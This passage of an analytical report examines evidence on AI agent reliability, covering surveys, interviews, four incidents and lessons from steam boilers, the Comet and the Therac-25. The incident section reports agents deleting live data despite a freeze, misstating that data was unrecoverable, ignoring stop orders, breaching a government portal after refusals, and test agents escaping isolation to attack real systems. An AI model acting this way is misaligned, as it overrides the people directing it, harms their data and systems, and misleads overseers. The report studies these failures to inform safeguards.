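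#### Short tasks and human checks

A limit of ten steps shows how far operators let an agent go, which may be less than the agent could manage. Because errors compound, an agent that completes 99% of its steps might finish 90% of ten-step jobs but only 37% of hundred-step jobs, so its operator would have good reason to keep jobs short. Another operator might report the same limit in a survey even though its agent could handle a hundred steps, because the operator has no way to confirm that it can.

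The interviews suggest that both explanations apply. In seven of the 20 cases, teams lacked tests that covered their work and relied on experts to review it. In five, correctness failures grew as tasks became more complex, which often led the team to add human checks. Two teams reported both problems. A company needs better evidence to solve the first problem and a better agent to solve the second, so it has to know which one it has before deciding to lengthen its agent's tasks. Teams also limited steps for a reason unrelated to reliability, which was to keep response times down.

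Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and instead compared versions on live users, asked for feedback or monitored the agent in use. In some work, feedback is slow. One team learned of its insurance-approval agent's mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients. An operator in that position could remove the reviewer and see no sign of trouble for weeks.

Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. Two of these teams said they sent experts the outputs with low confidence scores and a random sample of those with high scores. They need the random sample to estimate how often outputs with high scores are wrong.

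#### Restrictions on what agents can touch

Most teams made their agents dependable partly by giving them less freedom. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's cover, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan. That agent worked in an isolated copy of the system, and automated checks were run before any change went live.

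Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live computer systems and proposes a repair, but an engineer carries it out. Three teams ran agents in isolated or simulated environments. Another team matched the agent's permissions to those of the person using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

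About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, where a mistake usually does less harm and a colleague can correct it. These choices limit what anyone can infer from successful deployments. If a read-only agent has caused no harm for a year, that is good evidence that read-only access is safe, but little evidence that the same agent would be safe with a tool for paying refunds.

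#### Satisfied users

Of the survey respondents who had compared their agent with other ways of doing the same job, 83% preferred the agent. This is a reasonable measure of whether agents save time, but very weak evidence about rare harm. If the refund agent harmed one customer in 1,000, a survey of 500 customers would have a 61% chance of including nobody who was harmed, and one unhappy reply would barely change the average rating.

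Some errors please the customer. Someone who receives a refund twice is unlikely to complain, and an impostor who receives someone else's refund won't. Anthropic's employees got cheap and free goods from Claudius while its shop lost money. To find such errors, a company has to check payments against its records, even if customers rate it highly.

### What longer turns measure

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops, which is easily mistaken for evidence of reliability. According to *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late 2025 to over 45 minutes in early 2026. Only one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than that, so the increase describes the most extreme use of the product, not a typical session.

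A long turn shows that the agent kept working and that nobody stopped it. It doesn't show that the work was good, since an agent that spends 50 minutes on a useless approach also produces a long turn. It also doesn't show that the agent was unsupervised, since the user may have been watching throughout. Turn length also depends on speed. An agent that took twice as long over the same work would have turns twice as long without being more capable or more trusted. Turn length is therefore not comparable with METR's time horizon, which counts human working time.

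The increase still shows that some users now hand over longer stretches of work than they did a few months earlier, perhaps because they trust the agent more or are giving it different tasks. To learn whether they are right to do so, Anthropic would need to know how the longest turns ended, including how many results users kept and how much damage they had to repair.

### Surveys of companies

Surveys cover many more companies than interviews can, but managers answer from memory and may not know how their agents run. The most relevant series comes from VentureBeat, a technology news site, which asked companies whether they let agents change live systems based on automated checks alone. In July 2026, 75% of those with autonomous agents either allowed this for certain changes or were preparing to within a year. Plumb (2026) reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production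 changes* that the figure was 56% in August.

The headline figure includes companies that were still planning to allow such changes. In August, 32% of companies with autonomous agents already allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards it, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports an earlier round, and Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* gives July's sample size. The last column shows the share of companies where an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed a customer.

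| Round | Sample | Allow or plan changes on automated checks alone | Passed tests, then failed a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 157 | About 67% | 50% |
| July 2026 | 108 | 75% | 49% |
| August 2026 | 140 | 56% | 61% |

#### Whether the rounds are comparable

Small samples alone can't explain the drop from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 16% of respondents had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of the remaining companies, about 118. If a similar share had none in July, the 75% is a share of about 90 companies. With random samples of those sizes, the 19-point drop would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

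However, the samples were not random. Each round drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Plumb points out that support also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. Their larger share of the August sample can't explain the fall in total support. The July figures imply that support among everyone else was about 65%, so the larger share alone should have raised the August total by about two points.

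The change in companies' willingness to remove human review might reflect unrecorded differences between the companies surveyed in each round. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. A month earlier, the share of companies that fully trusted automated evaluation had nearly tripled, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. Large companies rarely change their tools or opinions that fast, so it is more likely that the rounds reached different kinds of company.

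The June round adds to the doubt because support rose from about 67% to 75% and then fell to 56%, which is not a steady retreat from autonomy. June's figure may also include companies without autonomous agents. Counting all respondents in August would lower that month's figure from 56% to 47%. VentureBeat would have to ask the same companies the same question each time to show that they had become more cautious.

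The failure figures are more consistent, with around half or more of companies in every round reporting a customer-facing failure after a successful internal test. This fits the maintainers' verdicts on code that had passed its tests. But the survey counted companies rather than failures, so a company with one minor fault in a million requests counts the same as one with a serious fault every week. The 61% figure is a good reason not to rely on internal tests alone, but a shop can't use it to estimate how often its own agent would fail.

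#### Different questions, different answers

Adoption surveys disagree even more widely. Solozobov lists estimates ranging from 2% to 57.3% for the share of organisations with agents in production. The low figure covers only deployment at scale, while the high one comes from a survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Much of the spread comes from different definitions of "in production".

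Two surveys by companies that sell AI services show how much the reported use of autonomous agents depends on the question asked. In Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), 59.5% of 200 senior leaders at large North American companies said that their organisations already ran agents autonomously in production. Two months earlier, ChapsVision (2026) had reported that only 10% of large companies had moved autonomous agents from pilots into full production. A company with a single agent that restarts a crashed server at night could answer yes to Caylent's question, but it probably wouldn't count towards ChapsVision's 10%.

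In Caylent's survey, 98% of leaders said they would let agents make changes in production under some conditions. Those conditions could be very strict. A manager who would only let an agent correct spelling on a test page, with an engineer standing by, could have agreed. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how many companies are ready to remove their reviewers.

Claims about human checking are just as hard to interpret. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that a person verifies 69% of decisions by AI agents, but this doesn't show that those people catch the mistakes. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment also reviewed commands before approving them, and most approved a plainly dangerous one.

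University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, a communications company. Of those surveyed, 74% said their organisation had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. The share was 81% among companies with the most mature rules for governing AI. Their agents may not have been any worse, since a company that watches its agents closely will find more reasons to switch one off. The most common reason for a rollback was exposure of customers' data, which switching off the agent can't reverse.

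## Failures of AI agents in use, 2025 and 2026

Surveys show how many companies have switched off an agent, but they rarely cover what the agent did or why nobody stopped it sooner. Four incidents are better documented because the people or companies involved gave their own accounts. These accounts show which safeguards were missing, though not how often agents fail.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using an agent from Replit, a software development platform, to build an app for SaaStr, his community for founders of software companies. He wrote on SaaStr that after nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

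Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent could still delete live data, so the freeze must have been only an instruction. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the production database, which the live app uses, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

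When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running commands without permission and told him that nobody could recover the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back, according to the engineer Vanlightly. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that reverses database changes. Lemkin nearly didn't try it because he had first relied on the agent's answer.

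The agent's explanation of its behaviour is no more dependable. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model can produce a sentence like that whatever the real cause was, so an investigator needs the log of commands.

Replit began separating development databases from live ones that weekend. Lemkin credited the company with fixing many of the problems, but he still questioned whether people without a developer should release paid apps that hold customers' data.

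### The AWS outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Verge's report, copied in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

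Amazon attributes the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argues that the same could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It also stresses that the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. It did not explain in its statement how engineers noticed or repaired the fault.

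The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Kiro may have chosen a destructive repair, and human error may have given it the power to carry the repair out. Both sides have reasons to emphasise their own version, since Amazon sells Kiro and the employees spoke anonymously. The two sides disagree about whether there was a second outage. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder reported seeing at least two "small but entirely foreseeable" outages after engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon calls the claim of a second event entirely false.

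The dispute matters more for judging how reliable Kiro is than for deciding what support an agent needs, because on either account a role with narrower permissions would have prevented the December outage.

### OpenClaw and a researcher's email

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She had tried it on a test inbox for weeks, and it worked well enough that she came to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she used it on a real inbox, asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed.

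OpenClaw started deleting Yue's email. She saw this on her phone and, as Tom's Hardware reported, twice ordered it to stop, in different words. It continued until she ran to the computer and ended its processes. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. It is unclear whether she recovered them.

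Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports Yue's explanation that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to fit within the amount of text the model can handle. If the condensed version left out her instruction to wait, the model no longer had it. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain why weeks of testing on an inbox too small to trigger compaction didn't reveal the problem. Her trial provided very little evidence about how the agent would handle the larger inbox.

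Yue's attempts to stop the agent failed because they were only more text for the same model, which was already acting against her instructions. Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model following instructions. If the agent deleted one email a second, it would have deleted another 60 for every minute she took to reach the computer.

The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, had broken a similar promise about discounts. Yue would need to change the agent's software or permissions before she could rely on such a promise.

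### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case involves an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. In June 2026 the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a Services Australia portal that gives researchers aggregate statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent gained unauthorised access and retrieved non-public data.

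OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or deleted anything. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

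Nobody noticed when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, so nobody intervened. The government's systems also failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it later in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked another organisation in July.

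| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
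| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the government, and for about 54 of those days it had not identified the breach. A rule requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they found them would therefore have saved only about 29 days. To report any sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they worked. OpenAI also caused a delay by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public, where almost 36 hours passed before staff saw the message in a daily check.

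#### Changes after the breach

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. An alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir*, 2026), and staff can then stop the training (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). Kwon said the alarm allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but one detected incident is not enough to tell how many others the alarm misses.

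The government asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected platform. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both companies would welcome a legal duty to report, but the government does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027. The review recommended that officials consider time limits for reporting, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations create no duty and set no start date.

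### Test agents that reached real systems

An attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, prompted OpenAI's review. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform during an evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then. Google had a similar failure in May, when a Gemini model reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

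Other developers have since searched their own records. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found no similar cases on Australian sites, Infobae reported. This is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have caught such cases.

These incidents are a warning for anyone who tests agents in large numbers. A shop that runs 1,000 copies of its refund agent on simulated requests could pay out real money if one of its test tools were still connected to the live payment system. The shop has to check that its test tools can't reach that system before it tests the agent.

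### Which support was missing

The table compares the four main cases by six kinds of support.

| Support | Replit | AWS | OpenClaw | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated environments | Missing: development work could change live data | Unclear | Used in the trial, but not for the real inbox | Missing: an internal agent could reach live websites |
| Limited permissions | Missing: the agent could delete live data during a freeze | Missing: the role allowed more than intended | Missing: the agent could delete when its job was to suggest | Partial: the portal refused requests but didn't keep the agent out |
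| Working stop | Missing: the freeze had no effect | Unclear | Missing by phone, worked at the computer | Missing: nobody was watching |
| Timely detection | Present: Lemkin was working with the agent | Unclear | Present: Yue saw the deletions happen | Missing: up to 54 days |
| Tested restore | A restore existed, but Lemkin doubted that it would work | Service returned after 13 hours | Unclear | Impossible for disclosed files |
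| Reporting route | Not needed: the user suffered the loss | Internal review | Not needed: the user suffered the loss | Missing: an email to an inbox for public tips |

Lemkin and Yue both thought they had kept control over their agents, having told them to change nothing without approval. The agents acted before anyone reviewed their actions, so in practice both deployments were unsupervised. Lemkin and Yue noticed quickly only because they happened to be paying attention. If Yue had gone to bed, OpenClaw might have worked through the whole inbox.

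Permissions that were too broad or too weakly enforced played a part in all four cases. This doesn't prove that such permissions make incidents more likely, because the table leaves out agents that had the same permissions and caused no trouble. If 95% of all agents had permissions like these, four randomly chosen incidents would all involve them 81% of the time, even if permissions made no difference. If only half of agents had them, the figure would be 6%. Nobody has published the true share. The better argument for limiting permissions is that it directly prevents some harmful actions. An agent without delete access to a mailbox can't delete email from it, whatever happens to the agent's instructions.

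Hindsight also makes a table like this look more conclusive than it is. After almost any accident, an investigator can name a control that would have prevented it, but can't tell from that accident alone whether the control would have been worth applying to thousands of uneventful jobs.

### What incident reports can't show

To calculate a failure rate, a company needs the number of runs as well as the number of failures, but incident reports almost never include the number of runs. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, but OpenAI would also have to disclose how many incidents it found and how many of those runs had internet access before others could calculate a rate. Even if only one run in 100 million led to unauthorised access, two billion runs would produce about 20 incidents.

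Public incidents aren't a random sample of failures either. Yue's story spread partly because her job is to make AI systems do what people want, and Lemkin already had an audience of software founders. The AWS outage became known because employees spoke to a newspaper. About 1,870 of the decision-makers in the Sinch survey said their organisation had rolled back or shut down an agent, but few of those organisations are likely to have published accounts as detailed as these four.

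Publicity probably also distorts which kinds of failure seem most common. Three of the four cases involve deletion, which people tend to notice at once, but the most common reason for a rollback in the Sinch survey was exposure of customers' data. Improper access to data can go unnoticed for months, as it did at the Medicare portal, where the agent retrieved aggregate statistics and parts of internal files. A shop that prepared only for the failures it had read about might protect its customers' addresses poorly.

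When many reports of a failure are based on one person's account, they are no more reliable than that account. Nearly all the articles about OpenClaw trace back to Yue's posts, and incident databases often reprint press reports. For instance, AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) is a copy of an article in The Register about Lemkin's posts.

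A single well-documented incident can still refute a claim that something is impossible. After the Replit incident, a safety case can't assume that an agent will obey a freeze, and after the OpenClaw incident, it can't assume that an agent will obey an order to stop. The shop can test for each failure by giving its agent a very long list of requests, telling it halfway through to stop, and checking whether it still makes payments.

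### People also delete databases

Amazon reasonably argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same outage without AI. Human engineers delete live data too. Lemkin posted that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him was never to touch the production database, and companies would hardly need that rule if nobody broke it. If agents make such mistakes less often than the people they replace, a few alarming stories are a poor reason to keep them out of production.

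The four cases can't show whether agents make fewer mistakes than people. In a fair comparison, people and agents would make the same kinds of changes, with the same permissions and the same review. Researchers would count every change, including those that caused no problems, and record how severe each failure was and how long the repair took. If, for example, engineers deleted live data once in 100,000 changes and agents did so twice, researchers would need records of more than two million changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

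Even if AI agents and human engineers made mistakes at the same rate, they might not cause the same amount of harm. An agent that made ten times as many changes as an engineer would cause ten times as many deletions. Many companies may also use the same model, so one weakness could cause similar failures at all of them, whereas one careless engineer usually affects one employer. However, a company can correct an agent's permissions everywhere at once, which is easier than changing the habits of a large staff.

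For refunds, the comparison is much easier, because failures are more common and the shop already has records of its employees' work. If an audit showed that employees made two harmful payments per 1,000 requests, the agent would have to handle about 1,500 randomly sampled requests without a harmful payment to show, with 95% confidence, that it did better. The shop would have to check the agent's payments as carefully as the employees'. It would also have to compare the worst errors separately, since an agent could misdirect fewer refunds than the employees and still disclose an address, which none of them had done.

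## Steam boilers, the Comet airliner and the Therac-25 as warnings

AI agents have been in use for only a few years, so nobody can yet trace one of their failures through to a lasting remedy. High-pressure steam boilers, the first jet airliner and a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine have longer histories. All three went into service before their makers understood how they could fail, and investigators later worked out which tests would have revealed the danger and which safeguards would have limited it. These histories apply to AI agents to the extent that agents resemble the machines.

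### High-pressure steam boilers

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure could give more power for less money, but Watt thought the risk of explosion was too great. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines anyway. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) compares what followed with the spread of computers into dangerous machinery. A journal version appeared in 1994, and IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

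Engineers soon learned a lot about engines, including how steam acts in a cylinder and how strong the parts were. They knew far less about boilers, the part that exploded. According to Leveson, they had little scientific understanding of how pressure builds up, how corrosion weakens a boiler or why boilers burst.

Boiler designers fitted two safety devices, a valve that released steam at a dangerous pressure and a lead plug that melted if the boiler overheated. Explosions continued to increase, partly because the designers had assumed that operators would be careful and competent. Owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding the devices, and few operators understood the engine's limits. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that steamboat engineers on the rivers of the American West served apprenticeships as short as three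 months. Operators and owners still took most of the blame. *Boiler Explosions*, a nineteenth-century Scientific American article, attributed a very large share of explosions to carelessness or mismanagement.

The design made some of that mismanagement likely. Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept making steam so the boat could leave sooner. The water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Crews knew that low water was associated with explosions, but not why. A trial run on open water would not have revealed the problem, because the pump ran while the boat was moving.

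#### Counting the dead

The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues cite, put the deaths at 3,270 for the same years, 28% more. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before that law passed. That is hard to reconcile with the yearly rates in Langlois and colleagues, which imply only about 390 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1851 and 1852, though explosions on other waters could account for some of the difference.

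#### Research and two laws

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate boilers. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the theory that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded, and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and confusion about the causes continued. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

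The first U.S. steamboat safety law, passed in 1838, was weak. It barred inspectors from having an interest in the manufacture of engines or boilers, but boat owners paid them $5 for each inspection, and the law gave no criteria for passing. *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992) calls its rules loosely worded. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect on explosions. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported a common argument against regulation, that owners would look after safety because accidents hurt their own interests.

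The law that the U.S. Congress passed in 1852 was much more specific. Inspectors had to test each high-pressure boiler every year with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Boats had to supply their boilers with enough water even when stopped, which addressed the explosions at docks. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's control. Engineers needed a licence, which they could lose for failing to report a serious accident. Anyone who deliberately weighed down a safety valve faced a $200 penalty and up to 18 months in prison.

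A writer in Scientific American recalled that disasters had constantly increased before the 1852 law and were comparatively few afterwards. The estimates in Langlois and colleagues support this for the number of explosions, but not for the risk per mile:

| Years | Person-miles a year | Explosions a year | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 90 million | 3.4 | 38 |
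| 1847–51 | 1,560 million | 13.6 | 9 |
| 1853–60 | 2,590 million | 5.9 | 2.3 |

Before the 1852 law, steamboat travel became about four times safer per mile, but traffic grew seventeenfold, so the number of explosions quadrupled. Newspaper readers saw more disasters even as each passenger's risk fell.

The law still made a large difference. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward, and their rates for 1853–60 average nearly three times the actual ones. Better pumps and gauges and the 1849 report arrived at about the same time as the law, so they may explain some of the difference. But the law covered only steamboats, and boilers elsewhere kept exploding. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had by then enforced high standards for boilers generally.

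#### Leveson's parallel with software

Leveson argued that computer hardware had advanced faster than software engineering, much as steam engines had advanced faster than boilers. Companies were adopting programming methods, and governments were sometimes requiring them, before anyone had tested whether they worked. She accepted computers in dangerous machinery but favored the approach of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who thought high voltage too dangerous and designed safety devices for it. Her model for software was a Canadian reactor's shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of simple code, backed by hardware that could catch some of its errors.

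The paper predates today's agents by decades. Its closest example to them is an expert system, an early kind of AI program, that an airline gave its maintenance staff. The staff came to depend on the program's decisions, and the quality of maintenance fell. Quality rose again after the airline changed the program to give only information, and only when staff asked for it.

### The de Havilland Comet

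The Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner. It cruised at up to 40,000 feet, so its cabin had to hold air at about 8.25 psi above the pressure outside. Every flight stretched the metal skin and let it relax. Engineers at de Havilland, the manufacturer, knew that repeated loading can crack metal, a process called fatigue. They expected that a cabin able to survive twice its working pressure would also be safe from fatigue.

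De Havilland had not done a fatigue test on a Comet fuselage like the ones in service. In 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers, the company repeatedly pressurised a section of the front fuselage. The section lasted about 18,000 cycles before it cracked at the corner of a window, and that number suggested the aircraft could fly safely for many years.

However, de Havilland had already used the same section for strength tests at up to twice the working pressure, which made it far more resistant to fatigue than the Comets that passengers flew in. The overload permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal held these stretched areas in compression. Each later pressure cycle had to overcome that compression before it could pull a crack open.

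The aircraft also had too little in its structure to stop a long crack from running through the cabin, and it carried no flight recorder to help investigators.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made about 1,290 pressurised flights, a fourteenth of the cycles in the test. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers modified them against several suspected causes, mainly fire. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up south of Naples, killing 21.

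The authorities then withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. At the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, investigators put a complete fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to simulate flights. Water stores much less energy than compressed air, so a burst does less damage to the evidence. The cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including those it had made in service. Wreckage from the seabed near Elba also contained a fatigue crack. De Havilland redesigned the fuselage, and a new Comet entered service in 1958. Manufacturers now generally use separate airframes for strength and fatigue tests.

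Leveson doesn't discuss the Comet in her papers on steam engines and the Therac-25. Applying the Comet's lesson to AI agents is an inference from the engineering, but the similarity is close because testing can change an agent too. Suppose a shop gives its refund agent 300 test requests and it gets nine wrong. The shop adds a rule to the agent's instructions for each mistake and runs the same 300 requests again. The agent now gets them all right, but it could still fail on about 3% of new requests. To find out, the shop needs to test it on a new sample of requests that weren't used to improve it.

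### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam reached a patient without the target in the way, it could burn or kill them.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which were independent devices that blocked the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, much of it from the Therac-20. Leveson (2017) points out in *The Therac-25* that the Therac-20 had the same software flaws, but its hardware kept them from harming anyone. The Therac-20's years of safe treatment were therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together.

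AECL had no good evidence about the software alone. Its original analysis of accident risk left out software errors. Leveson and Clark Turner's investigation, published in 1993, described two such errors. One occurred when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register the change and could deliver the strong beam without the target. Only operators who had become fast at typing were likely to trigger the error.

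The other error involved a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine. At zero, the software skipped a check on the turntable's position, so the check did not stop the beam if an operator pressed the button at that moment with the turntable in the wrong place. Someone who pressed the button 50 times at random moments, with the turntable in the wrong place each time, would have had an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

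Hospitals also lacked the support to recognise an overdose. The machine showed cryptic error codes, often for minor faults, and operators could usually resume treatment by pressing a key. It had no independent check that the dose was right. Users didn't learn of overdoses elsewhere. After its first accident in 1986, a hospital in Texas asked AECL about other cases. AECL said it knew of none, although patients in Georgia and Ontario had already suffered overdoses.

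Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six people massive radiation overdoses, and some of them died. (Leveson's steam-engine paper gives seven accidents and four deaths, but her later article gives six accidents.) After one of the early accidents, its manufacturer, AECL, blamed a switch, modified the machine and updated its risk assessment. According to Leveson, the assessment led to dangerous complacency, and the overdoses continued.

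AECL eventually added hardware safety devices. Leveson writes that the US Food and Drug Administration's first response was impressive once it understood the accidents, but that its later follow-through was weak. Similar radiation accidents have happened since.

Leveson applies the Therac-25 case to software in aircraft, power plants, weapons and medical devices. Her article doesn't mention AI agents, but a company that removes a human reviewer from an agent makes a change similar to AECL's. Suppose the refund agent has worked for a year with an employee approving every payment, and one request in 1,000 has ended in harm. If the agent proposed ten harmful payments per 1,000 requests and the employee stopped nine of them, removing the employee would increase the harm tenfold. The shop can estimate the increase in advance by counting the payments the employee stopped.

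#### Leveson's objection to calculated risks

Leveson also rejects probability estimates for software failures. She writes that in every software-related accident she has studied, somebody had used a risk calculation to persuade decision-makers that the accident couldn't happen. She prefers the rule in the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only facts that others can verify from observations, measurements or tests.

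Her objection is strongest when engineers assign a tiny probability to a failure they have never measured. It is weaker for refunds, because harmful payments happen often enough for engineers to count them. A record of 3,000 checked requests would satisfy the Navy's rule, but a forecast of next month's failures would not.

### Scott's motor sledges

Captain Robert Falcon Scott took three motor sledges to Antarctica in 1910. *What went wrong with Scott's Antarctic motor sledges?* (Alp, 2025) describes two short sets of snow trials in Norway. In the second, a sledge towed 3.2 tons. Scott planned to give each sledge no more than 1.5 tons on the way to the South Pole, which seemed to leave a generous margin.

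Nobody had measured how much a sledge could tow over the colder Antarctic snow, where friction was much greater. A bench test had already shown that the engine's output fell from 13.4 to 7.5 horsepower after an hour at full load. The expedition also had little mechanical support. Reginald Skelton, the engineer who had led most of the testing, left before it sailed. The expedition brought only about 30 spares for the wooden rollers, and each track ran on 74 of them.

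One sledge fell through the sea ice while the ship was being unloaded. Unloading also damaged the rollers of the other two so badly that the sledges missed the autumn journeys, which could have served as trials. On the journey south their engines overheated, and together they covered about 80 of the planned 800 miles. A later German expedition ordered similar sledges and replaced the wooden rollers with aluminium ones.

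Alp doubts that more trials in Antarctica would have made the sledges reliable, but thinks they could have persuaded Scott to lighten the loads. He does not connect the sledges to AI, and apparently no published work does. The comparison is useful mainly because of Scott's precautions. Scott wrote that he did "not count on the motors", and he gave their crew instructions for continuing on foot if the sledges broke down. The crew followed them when the engines failed. Leveson notes that an unreliable system can still be very safe, and a good fallback is one way to achieve this.

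### Differences between these machines and AI agents

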